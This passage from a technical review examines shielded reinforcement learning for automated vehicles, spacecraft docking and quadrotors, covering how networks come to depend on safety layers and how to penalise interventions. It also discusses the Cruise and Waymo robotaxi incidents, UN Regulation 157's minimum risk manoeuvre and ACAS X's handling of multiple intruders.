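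The tests were also easier than real driving. The car knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and the scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists. The researchers left out a busier T-junction where the restricted car mostly stopped and could not reach its goal. They also removed scenes that began outside the safe set, because the proof requires starting inside it. About 1,450 test scenarios remained across the three junctions. With no collisions in those scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the average collision rate is about 0.2%, so any claim of a lower rate depends on the proof.

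Wang and Althoff (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, returned to motorway driving with a learner that had continuous actions, each a plan of acceleration and steering for the next two seconds. Their shield projected each plan onto a nearby safe one, which had to end in a state from which the car could stay safe indefinitely. The learner never caused a collision or left the road in training. An unrestricted learner did one or the other in almost every episode for the first third of its training.

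Wang and Althoff also compared their reachability-based shield with one based on barrier functions, using random actions and plans of increasing length. The barrier functions assumed that other vehicles might brake hard but would stay in their lanes. This assumption failed more often as the plans grew longer, and the car caused more accidents. With the reachability-based shield, which allowed for lane changes, the car caused no accidents.

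The safety check was slightly too slow for real-time driving. It took 0.47 seconds on average, but the car needed a new plan every 0.4 seconds. Wang and Althoff expect that removing the slower Python parts of the program would help.

### Fallbacks and excluded collisions

None of the three Munich papers reports how often the fallback took over, so readers cannot tell how much of the driving the learner did itself. Zhong and colleagues make the same argument for robots. In the junction study, the program must have detected each case, because the learner lost 10 points whenever no ordinary action passed the checks.

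At the start of 16.5% of Wang and Althoff's 2,816 scenarios, the program could not find a safe plan for the car's speed and distance. They removed these scenarios, which left 2,352. Each scenario started from the recorded state of a human driver, so the verifier would apparently reject many situations that people drive in every day. The lane-changing study also found that human drivers sometimes kept less than the safe distance. A self-driving car could enter such a state whenever somebody cut in closely, and it would then need its fallback.

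The collision figures also depend on which collisions are counted. The researchers excluded those that other vehicles caused, because recorded vehicles follow their original paths whatever the learner does. If the learner slows down, the vehicle behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have braked. When Wang and Althoff tested their shield with random actions, collisions caused by other vehicles ended 11.5% of the runs. Excluding them makes sense when the other vehicles cannot react, but it leaves open whether a cautious car would be hit from behind more often in real traffic. Answering that requires simulated drivers who react realistically, or tests on the road.

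### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have only recently begun to test shields in detailed driving simulators. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, describes its experiments as the first to use shields for collision avoidance in realistic simulators. One set used the CARLA simulator and a shield that could handle delayed observations, and another tested automated valet parking. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the researchers wrote that they knew of no earlier benchmark comparing masks based on the car's current state in a high-fidelity driving simulator.

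Many recent shields use predictions instead of proofs. The shield in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) simulates the learner's action with a motion planner and checks the result against the predicted paths of nearby vehicles. This blocks fewer actions than checking against everything those vehicles could do. But if a driver does something the shield did not predict, an action that passed the check can still lead to a crash.

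A simpler check uses the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by how fast it is closing. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), a car had to join a line of automated vehicles. The shield allowed a lane change only if the time to collision with the vehicles ahead and behind was at least two seconds. Collisions fell almost to zero, but the car abandoned the manoeuvre instead. The check would also miss the danger in the earlier example of a close follower. Two cars 5 m apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing, but they collide if the front car brakes hard.

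In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) tried to look further ahead without a complete model of the environment. Their agent moves around a grid map of a city by choosing whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction to the north. A neural network learns the probability that each manoeuvre will be safe from start to finish. The shield multiplies the agent's preference for each manoeuvre by this probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

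On the larger of two maps, a shield trained in advance reduced violations almost to zero. An agent whose shield learned alongside it had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent choosing among the same manoeuvres, and 83% fewer than an agent trained with a safety constraint. This type of shield makes unsafe choices less likely but does not rule them out. For example, if an unshielded agent would choose a completely safe manoeuvre 10% of the time and one with only a 1% chance of being safe the other 90%, the shielded agent still chooses the dangerous one about 8% of the time. The shield's safety estimate also covers only the current manoeuvre, so it ignores dangers that begin at the next junction. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct safety rules and noise-free sensors.

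Other recent work uses safe sets to guide training without strictly limiting the car's actions. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use safe distances to shape the reward and to decide which of up to 11 neural networks should drive. They report better safety and efficiency than competing methods in the CARLA simulator, which gave the program the exact states of nearby vehicles. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns a safe set from data on extreme driving and penalises the learner for leaving it. It leaves moving obstacles to future work.

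Large-scale training can still depend on collision penalties. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner trained in 512 simulated environments at once. It lost 3.5 points for a collision and gained 0.5 for reaching its goal. Counting only these two terms, a car that crashed on one trip in eight and reached its goal on the other seven would score the same as a car that never moved.

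Computing time is one obstacle to adding a verifier at this scale. If every check took as long as Wang and Althoff's, checking one action in each of the 512 environments would take about four minutes on a single processor core. With the checks divided equally among the 128 cores available in that experiment, each step would still take nearly two seconds.

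## What a network learns when its actions are restricted

In the left-turn study, Bouton and colleagues tested the restricted learner only with its mask on, so the absence of collisions does not show that the network itself had learned to drive safely. The proof that the policy and shield are safe together does not require the network to have learned this. Researchers can test whether it has by training an agent with a shield and then switching the shield off. In many of these experiments the agents became much less safe, although some remained safe.

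### Why unsafe preferences survive training

A reinforcement learner finds out that an action is bad from the rewards that follow it. If a shield always blocks the action, those rewards never arrive. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the blocked action can look like a safe alternative to the learner and may well end up in the final policy.

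With masking, the network gets no direct information about the blocked action. In the earlier example, the car's policy gave a probability of 0.6 to accelerating towards the wall, and the mask removed that action. Training then adjusts only the relative probabilities of the three braking and coasting actions. The network's score for accelerating in that state changes only as a side effect of what it learns elsewhere. If somebody later removes the mask, the car may still accelerate most of the time.

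When the shield replaces uncertified actions, the difficulty is that a policy relying on the shield can earn the same reward as one that is safe without it. Suppose the car is 14 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where full braking is the only certified action. If a policy proposes accelerating, the shield brakes instead, so the car moves exactly as it would under a policy that proposes braking and earns the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor either policy. The network's random starting weights and what it has learned in similar states determine which one it learns. If accelerating earns more reward further from the wall, the network may well propose it here too.

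### Spacecraft docking with the safety layer switched off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, safety layer and training method. After training, they ran every agent 100 times with the safety layer on and 100 times with it off.

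In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target. It succeeds if it comes within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s, and crashes if it arrives faster. The safety layer enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

Hamilton and colleagues compared four safety layers. Two used the simplex architecture, in which a backup controller takes over at the last moment, and two used projection. Each type had one version that used a formula for the safe set and another that simulated the backup controller at every step.

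The table shows results for agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates a policy using only that policy's own recent actions. Half of the agents lost 0.001 points each time the layer intervened. Each arrow goes from the share of runs in which the agents docked with the layer on to the share with it off. Violations are averages per run with the layer off.

| Task and safety layer | Docked, no penalty | Violations, no penalty | Docked, penalty | Violations, penalty |
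|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, simplex, formula | 85% → 83% | 155 | 88% → 89% | 1.2 |
| 2D, simplex, simulation | 92% → 34% | 148 | 73% → 46% | 148 |
| 2D, projection, formula | 96% → 23% | 127 | 93% → 80% | 153 |
| 2D, projection, simulation | 96% → 19% | 115 | 95% → 77% | 156 |
| 3D, simplex, formula | 60% → 55% | 134 | 94% → 93% | 1.0 |
| 3D, simplex, simulation | 50% → 44% | 152 | 89% → 92% | 1.2 |
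| 3D, projection, formula | 68% → 54% | 133 | 89% → 89% | 6.0 |
| 3D, projection, simulation | 3% → 0% | 90 | 3% → 0% | 78 |

The drop from 92% to 34% is clear evidence of dependence, because the same agents took both tests. But docking rates alone can miss dependence. In the first row, the agents without a penalty docked almost as often with the layer off, but they committed 155 violations in an average run of 230 steps. They had learned to reach the target but not to obey the speed limit, which the layer had always enforced.

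The penalty almost eliminated violations in four of the eight rows. In the other three 2D rows, violations stayed the same or rose, and in the last row the agents hardly ever docked under any conditions. Perhaps the penalty failed in these cases because it was too small. An agent that triggered the layer 200 times lost only 0.2 points, whereas docking earned 1 point. In 2D, agents with a penalty and a projection layer still triggered the layer about 200 times per run. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

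Agents that differed only in their random seed also varied in how much they depended on the safety layer. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a safety layer always risks creating this dependence, and that which agents develop it depends on chance.

A gap of 20 percentage points between two rows may be noise. For comparison with each layer, Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents without any layer and penalised them for breaking the limits. The layer apparently played no part in training these four groups of agents, yet in 2D they docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of runs with the layer off. The comparisons between on and off are more reliable.

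These agents, trained and flown without a layer, averaged about one violation per run. Their results were as good as those of the best agents trained with a layer, and more consistent. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward usually matters more for training than safe exploration does. Relying on the reward instead requires the agent to break the limits many times while it learns, which is harmless in a simulator but could destroy a real spacecraft. It also doesn't guarantee safety after training, since the agents still averaged about one violation per run.

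On the pendulum task, most PPO agents balanced equally well with and without the layer and never triggered it in the tests. The exception was a group trained on the layer's action whenever it had overridden the agent's own. These agents triggered the layer about 28 times in each 200-step run, and when it was turned off, the pendulum went past its permitted angle after 65 steps on average.

Krasowski and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated quadrotor. When they recorded the executed action instead of the proposed one, the share of steps in which the shield replaced the action rose from 23% to 86% for a version of PPO, but fell from 12% to 7% for TD3, which can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. PPO assumes its data come from its current policy, and the shield's actions break that assumption. The best way to record an intervention therefore depends on the learning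 algorithm.

Agents trained with another algorithm in the docking experiments, soft actor-critic (SAC), provide little evidence about dependence because they rarely docked at all, partly because the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind. The networks were also small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

### Removing a shield suddenly or gradually

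Könighofer and colleagues studied a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. At each crossing, the shield estimates the risk of a collision over the next 15 steps and blocks any direction whose risk is above a threshold. In one experiment, the rewards encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which required it to get dangerously close.

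Some agents also lost 100 points for every direction the shield blocked, the same penalty as for losing a game. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a 1% threshold, plus penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% threshold, plus penalty | 741 | 925 |

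When the agents played without a shield, the one trained without a shield won the most games. With the 1% threshold, the penalty recovered fewer than half of the wins lost by training with a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent had trouble learning from the penalties because a blocked move might lead to a collision only several steps later. The penalty was also the same for a move with a 2% risk of collision as for one certain to cause one, so it didn't reflect how dangerous each move was.

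Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) got a more encouraging result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their agents moved around six small grid worlds that they could only partly see, with tasks such as avoiding patrolling robots. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. In two of the four settings, the researchers removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six worlds.

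| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Even after the shield was suddenly removed, the agents committed half as many violations as agents that had never had one, the opposite of what happened in Snake. A likely reason is that Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was gone, so the agents could still find out what the blocked actions did, while Könighofer and colleagues tested their policies without further training.

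Rewards in the grid worlds were also so rare that an unshielded agent might crash long before it found one. In a maze with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it survived and reached the exit after about 47 steps. A shielded learner could therefore find a good route early and keep using it.

To remove the shield gradually, Carr and colleagues applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0 over time. The agent occasionally experienced the result of a bad choice while the shield still prevented most of them. Because this method allows some failures, it is suitable for a simulator but not for a car learning on a public road.

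Carr and colleagues give two reasons for removing a shield. It may be too cautious, particularly when entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous. A network that runs alone is also easier to verify formally, because the analysis does not have to include the shield.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

How a shield intervenes also affects what the network learns. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All three methods used the same safe set. They trained with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each.

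None of the shielded agents violated the safety constraints. Without a shield, three of the five algorithms produced agents with violation rates of 94% or more in the final tests. But a network can learn to be safe without a shield if the task is easy enough. Unshielded PPO with a short list of possible actions had no violations, and none of the shielded versions earned more reward.

The table shows the reward in the final tests, where values closer to zero are better. For replacement (executing a random safe action) and projection, it also shows how often the shield changed the action. It leaves out the figures for masking, which are not comparable because Krasowski and colleagues measured masking by the size of the safe action set.

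| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39, 23% | −0.31, 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13, 2% | −0.34, 46% | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.19, 12% | −0.25, 26% | −0.16 |

Replacement performed best on average over all five algorithms, but none of the three methods was best for every algorithm. Masking was best with TD3 and worst with continuous PPO. Results also varied widely between training runs. For discrete PPO, the standard deviations were about 0.15, not much smaller than the gap between replacement and projection.

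Projection needed the most interventions, partly because the actions it executes usually lie on the edge of the safe action set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left few safe actions at the next step. In the earlier example of the car and the wall, projection lowers the proposed acceleration from 2 to just under 1.75 m/s². Half a second later, the car has barely enough room to stop, so the shield must reject everything except full braking. A random safe action between −4 and 1.75 m/s² would average about −1.1 m/s² and usually leave the car with room to spare.

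Masking may have done poorly with continuous PPO because of how the researchers implemented it. Their version rescales the full range of actions to fit inside the safe action set, and it requires both to be boxes with the same centre. This requirement would be a problem for the car, whose accelerations run from −4 to 2 m/s², with a centre of −1. When full braking is the only safe action, no range centred on −1 lies inside the safe action set, so the method leaves no action to choose. Masking discrete actions does not have this problem, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it particularly easy to implement.

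### Action aliasing

Another disadvantage of projection is that several unsafe proposals can lead to the same safe action, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. For the car 20 m from the wall, accelerations of 1.8, 1.9 and 2 m/s² all become about 1.75 m/s². All three earn the same reward, so the learner cannot tell from the reward that 1.8 was closer to being acceptable than 2.

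This matters because many algorithms improve a network by following a gradient, which indicates how a small change in its weights would affect the return. Suppose the policy π proposes an action u, and the shield projects it to Φ(u). By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of three factors:

- how the proposal u changes with the network's weights;
- how the executed action Φ(u) changes with the proposal;
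- how the return changes with the executed action.

If the car proposes 1 m/s², the shield doesn't change the action and the middle factor is 1. If it proposes 2 m/s², a slightly different proposal leads to the same executed action, so the middle factor and the whole product are 0. The network then receives no signal to change its proposal, however bad that proposal is.

When the network sets several controls, projection removes only part of the gradient. Suppose the car also steers, and the safety limit applies only to its acceleration. Projection lowers excessive acceleration to the limit and leaves the steering unchanged. The network can still learn to steer better, but it learns nothing about how far its acceleration was above the limit. In general, the gradient loses the component perpendicular to the edge of the safe action set.

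Designers can include the shield in the policy, so that the gradient passes through it as described above, or treat it as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do in their proof about reward. In the latter case, the algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each proposal. All proposals that the shield maps to the same safe action have the same true return, but the critic learns this only approximately, so the gradient need not vanish completely.

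Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same in both designs. The designs differ in how easily training reaches that return. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the shield was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections this design matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments. Making the shield part of the policy requires more computation, because the program must compute how the projection changes with small changes in the proposal.

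### What a penalty for interventions changes

A penalty can restore the missing information if it grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a penalty of 1 point per m/s², the car loses 0.25 points for proposing 2 m/s² and 0.05 for proposing 1.8. Proposing a lower acceleration now raises the return, even though the car moves in the same way. A fixed penalty would be the same for both proposals, so the learner would have no indication of which way to adjust its proposal until it tried a certified action.

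In a 2023 study by Markgraf and Althoff, agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with fixed penalties or none. Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 with real quadrotors. When the shield is part of the policy, designers usually add a similar term to the network's training loss instead of changing the reward.

The penalty for proposing uncertified actions also gives a policy that brakes a higher return than one that relies on the shield to brake. Without it, the two would earn the same return. The penalty does not lower the highest return that a perfect shield allows, because the best safe policy can avoid it by proposing only certified actions. However, the penalty separates the two policies only in states that the agent visits during training.

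Krasowski and colleagues tested a fixed penalty on the quadrotor. They tried replacing unsafe actions with a random safe action and with the action of a fixed fail-safe controller. The table shows how often the shield changed an action in the final tests, without and with the penalty.

| Algorithm | Random safe action | Fail-safe controller | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 23% → 10% | 27% → 8% | 47% → 44% |
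| PPO, discrete actions | 2% → 0% | 41% → 1% | 46% → 2% |
| TD3, continuous actions | 12% → 13% | 5% → 5% | 26% → 26% |
| SAC, continuous actions | 5% → 5% | 17% → 4% | 52% → 49% |

The penalty helped most with the fail-safe controller, where it cut the intervention rate by more than two thirds for three of the four algorithms. Reward did not always rise when interventions fell. With this controller, it rose from −0.34 to −0.19 for discrete PPO but fell slightly, from −0.27 to −0.31, for continuous PPO.

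With projection, the fixed penalty almost eliminated interventions for discrete actions but hardly changed them for continuous ones. Aliasing may explain part of this difference, since a fixed penalty does not indicate how a continuous policy should change its action. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the fail-safe controller also gives the same response to many different proposals, and the penalty worked with that controller for two of the three continuous algorithms. Another possible cause is that projection keeps the quadrotor near the edge of the safe set, where even a good policy may often propose actions the shield rejects.

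A low intervention rate does not prove that the network is safe without the shield. At a rate of 2%, the shield overrides the agent once every 50 steps on average, and a single bad action may cause a crash. Krasowski and colleagues measured these rates with the shield on, which kept the quadrotor away from states it might otherwise reach. Hamilton and colleagues tested the agent's dependence on the shield more directly by switching it off.

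### Whether dependence matters

If the shield always stays on, it may not matter what the network would do without it. The Snake results support this. Each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 of its 1,000 games with a shield, but between 698 and 870 without one. The shielded agents also earned more reward during training. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield should stay on when the agent is in use. The designer can then leave safety to the verifier and train the network only to do its task well, as Bouton and colleagues did for the left turn.

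This argument is strong when the shield tolerates no failure, its model is accurate and it always responds in time. Könighofer and colleagues cannot guarantee that their own shield will respond in time. In 200 measurements on one map, looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds. They therefore recommend their method only where the agent can wait for an answer. A car in the middle of a junction often cannot wait, and a network that depends on the shield is a poor substitute for it when the answer comes late.

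The network's dependence on the shield also matters when the shield's model is wrong. In the earlier example of a wet road, the car always took the highest acceleration the shield permitted and hit the wall. If the network had braked fully from the start, 20 m from the wall, the car would have stopped with 3.3 m to spare, even with the same faulty shield. Penalizing interventions would not necessarily teach the network to brake that early, because it can drive at the edge of the safe set without penalty as long as it brakes when the shield would have made it brake.

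The network's choices also affect safety when the shield tolerates a small risk at each step, since these risks add up over a run. A penalty for interventions does not discourage the network from taking these risks, because the shield never intervenes against a certified action. The designer has to set a risk budget or penalize the learner for the risk of the permitted actions it takes.

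## Evidence from deployed cars and aircraft

Neither Cruise nor Waymo, the two robotaxi companies discussed here, is known to have used a reinforcement learner restricted by a verifier. Aircraft collision avoidance systems do not use one either. They advise pilots using handwritten rules or a table computed in advance. But robotaxis have fallback manoeuvres, and the aircraft systems combine separate responses to several threats. The left-turn study assumes that its fallback is safe and that answers worked out for one hazard at a time can be combined, so the record of these cars and aircraft is relevant to both assumptions.

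### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. According to Fortune (2024), it dragged her 20 feet (6 m) and severely injured her.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Exponent's findings, as summarised in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the robotaxi correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first impact. After hitting her, it misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind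 this choice. The robotaxi did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position.

Pulling over and stopping in place can each be a reasonable fallback. After a side impact, pulling over takes the car out of the path of traffic, which is one of the conditions for stopping safely. With a person underneath, the car has to stay where it is. Cruise's software was capable of stopping in place, but it chose to pull over because its estimate of the situation was wrong.

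The safety proofs apply only if such errors are absent or bounded. That condition is especially doubtful for a fallback, which may have to start just after a crash, when a person can be somewhere the sensors do not cover.

The public evidence comes mainly from investigations that Cruise paid for. Koopman (2024), in a safety analysis of the crash, relied on a redacted version of Exponent's report and a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm's clients included both Cruise and its part-owner GM (Smith, 2024). The technical findings are that Cruise's own software was at fault, so they are probably not too favorable to the company. There is more dispute about what Cruise told officials. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

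### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected 130,000 customers at its peak turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that some stopped inside junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo, which operated about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, suspended its service that evening.

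Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it goes, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which may have cut some cars off from the people who could help them.

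A made-up example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every 100 minutes on a normal day, and each answer takes one minute. Ten requests arrive per minute, so a staff of 20 can easily keep up. If a blackout makes each car ask every 20 minutes, 50 requests arrive per minute and the queue at first grows by 30 a minute. Once 300 cars are waiting, the next one waits 15 minutes.

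Asking a human is also the last fallback that Zhong and colleagues propose for robots. It works when one robot needs help, but the cars in a fleet share the same staff, and a blackout makes many of them need help at once. Testing the fallback on one car at a time would not reveal this problem.

Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that stopped robotaxis also blocked one another, so somebody might have to free them in a particular order. He suggests that this is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. A verifier that models only one car would not detect this kind of problem either. It could correctly certify that the car can stop without hitting anything, yet hundreds of stopped cars could still block fire engines after an earthquake, a danger that Axios raises. Preventing this would require a model that includes the rest of the fleet.

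During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves. It then announced a software update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). This should shorten the queue, but a car may sometimes go when a person would have told it to wait.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Regulators have also had to define a fallback. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without driver input at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A driver must be available to take over, so the regulation is not designed for robotaxis.

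When the system can no longer cope, it asks the driver to take control. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. This may start no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. The main requirements are:

- The car slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s² except briefly or after a severe failure.
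- It stops wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances, changing lanes if it is able to and this reduces the risk. Otherwise it stops in its own lane.
- The system then switches off, and the car stays put until a person moves it.

At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed for the 10 seconds after a takeover request covers 361 m. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 163 m. The system therefore has to keep driving safely for over half a kilometre after the request. For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching them.

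The limit on braking gives the traffic behind more time to react. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The rules for these lane changes resemble the worst-case assumptions of a verifier. If the sensors detect no vehicle approaching in an ordinary lane, the system has to assume that a car is just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. It should not force that car to brake harder than 3.7 m/s².

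But the regulation requires the car to minimise risk, not to prove that the risk is below some threshold. A car with no better option can comply by stopping in a live motorway lane. This requirement is closer to Bouton and colleagues' rule of taking the safest available action than to a fallback policy that a verifier has checked in advance.

Under the regulation's separate rule for imminent collisions, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a crash. It brakes as hard as necessary or swerves. Afterwards the system keeps operating, and the car may drive off again by itself. After a collision, the car must respond as national traffic law requires, for instance by stopping, if a competent and careful driver would have recognised the collision. This requirement addresses the kind of mistake the Cruise car made, but the software must still identify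 what the car has hit.

### How aircraft systems handle several intruders

Aircraft collision avoidance systems are the last layer of protection after flight planning and air traffic control. They tell pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. The older system, TCAS, follows handwritten rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table to pick the action with the lowest expected cost. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes both as accepted international standards.

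*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes how ACAS X was designed to work. A near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a penalty of 1. An alert carries a penalty of 0.0025, which discourages needless warnings. The designers compute the table by dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes the value iteration used for the left turn.

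For one intruder, the table covers five variables and about 15 million states. Each additional intruder would add at least three variables. If these were its relative altitude, its vertical speed and the time to a potential collision, a second intruder would raise the total to about 480 billion states on the same grid.

ACAS X therefore looks up the costs for each intruder separately and then combines them. Asmar and Kochenderfer illustrate two ways of doing this with invented costs:

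| Action | Cost for intruder 1 | Cost for intruder 2 | Sum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 13 | 15 | 28 | 15 |
| Climb | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Descend | 7 | 8 | 15 | 8 |

Adding the costs favours climbing, while comparing the higher of each action's two costs favours descending. The second method corresponds to the minimum rule for safety probabilities and has the same flaw, because the best continuations for the two intruders may conflict. Both methods rank actions instead of blocking them, so unlike a threshold, they always recommend one.

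The flaw can delay a warning. If the best action against each intruder alone is to do nothing, both methods recommend doing nothing. An aircraft with one intruder above and another below may need to climb early to pass over both, but neither set of costs favors an early climb. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that alerts can come too late in this situation.

### Conflicting advice

When the best response to one intruder is to climb and the best response to another is to descend, ACAS X can tell the pilot to level off, keeping the vertical speed within 250 feet per minute up or down. The system also sends messages to intruders that have a collision avoidance system, telling the one above not to descend and the one below not to climb. If two aircraft choose the same direction, the one with the lower address number normally keeps its choice and the other has to reverse.

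These messages act as a contract between the aircraft, and levelling off can fail if an intruder is not part of it. In one of Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulated encounters, two intruders were only 170 feet apart in altitude. An aircraft flying exactly between them would be 85 feet vertically from each, which counts as a near-collision if they are also close horizontally. Intruders with collision avoidance systems would be expected to move apart and make room, but intruders without them would continue on course. The design therefore forbids levelling off within 150 feet vertically of an intruder that has no system. In a test with 500,000 encounters, removing this rule raised near-collisions from 4.1% to 7.2% of the number that would have occurred without any collision avoidance.

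A contract also fails if a pilot ignores the advice, which has been a particular concern since the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen. In simulations where both aircraft had ACAS X, there were 0.33% as many near-collisions as without any system. This rose to 3.8% when the pilot of the aircraft with priority did not respond.

These details come from the 2013 design. The exact rules and costs may have changed before the American standards body RTCA published the full standard, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018). *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the UN's aviation agency ICAO, made ACAS X an additional way to meet the international requirement for collision avoidance equipment.

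### Simulations with several intruders

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) tested both ways of combining the costs from two intruders, adding them or taking the higher one for each action. The tests used 500,000 encounters between one aircraft with a collision avoidance system and two without. Both methods led to fewer near-collisions and alerts than TCAS. Adding the costs led to more near-collisions than taking the higher one, because it counts the penalty for alerting once per intruder and so discourages alerts. In a version with no reward for staying silent, taking the higher cost was almost four times as safe as TCAS with perfect sensors and twice as safe with realistic sensor noise.

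Asmar and Kochenderfer later simulated a wider range of three-aircraft encounters, in which the two methods performed almost equally well. The table gives their results for ACAS X when it compares the higher costs. Induced near-collisions happened with the system but would not have happened without it. The counts are not comparable between pairs of rows, because those for one equipped aircraft leave out near-collisions between the other two.

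| Aircraft with a system | System | Near-collisions per million encounters | Of these, induced | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | ACAS X | 1,160 | 143 | 46.0% |
| One | TCAS | 1,450 | 202 | 64.2% |
| Two | ACAS X | 1,770 | 311 | 62.0% |
| Two | TCAS | 1,950 | 217 | 78.5% |
| Three | ACAS X | 1,200 | 44 | 64.5% |
| Three | TCAS | 1,400 | 65 | 80.2% |

ACAS X was safer overall in every case, but with two equipped aircraft it induced 43% more near-collisions than TCAS. Asmar and Kochenderfer attribute many of these to advice that resolved the conflict with the other equipped aircraft but moved the pilot towards the unequipped one. This is the closest evidence here to the failure in the left-turn analysis, since avoiding one hazard created danger from another. It was uncommon, at about three cases in 10,000 encounters.

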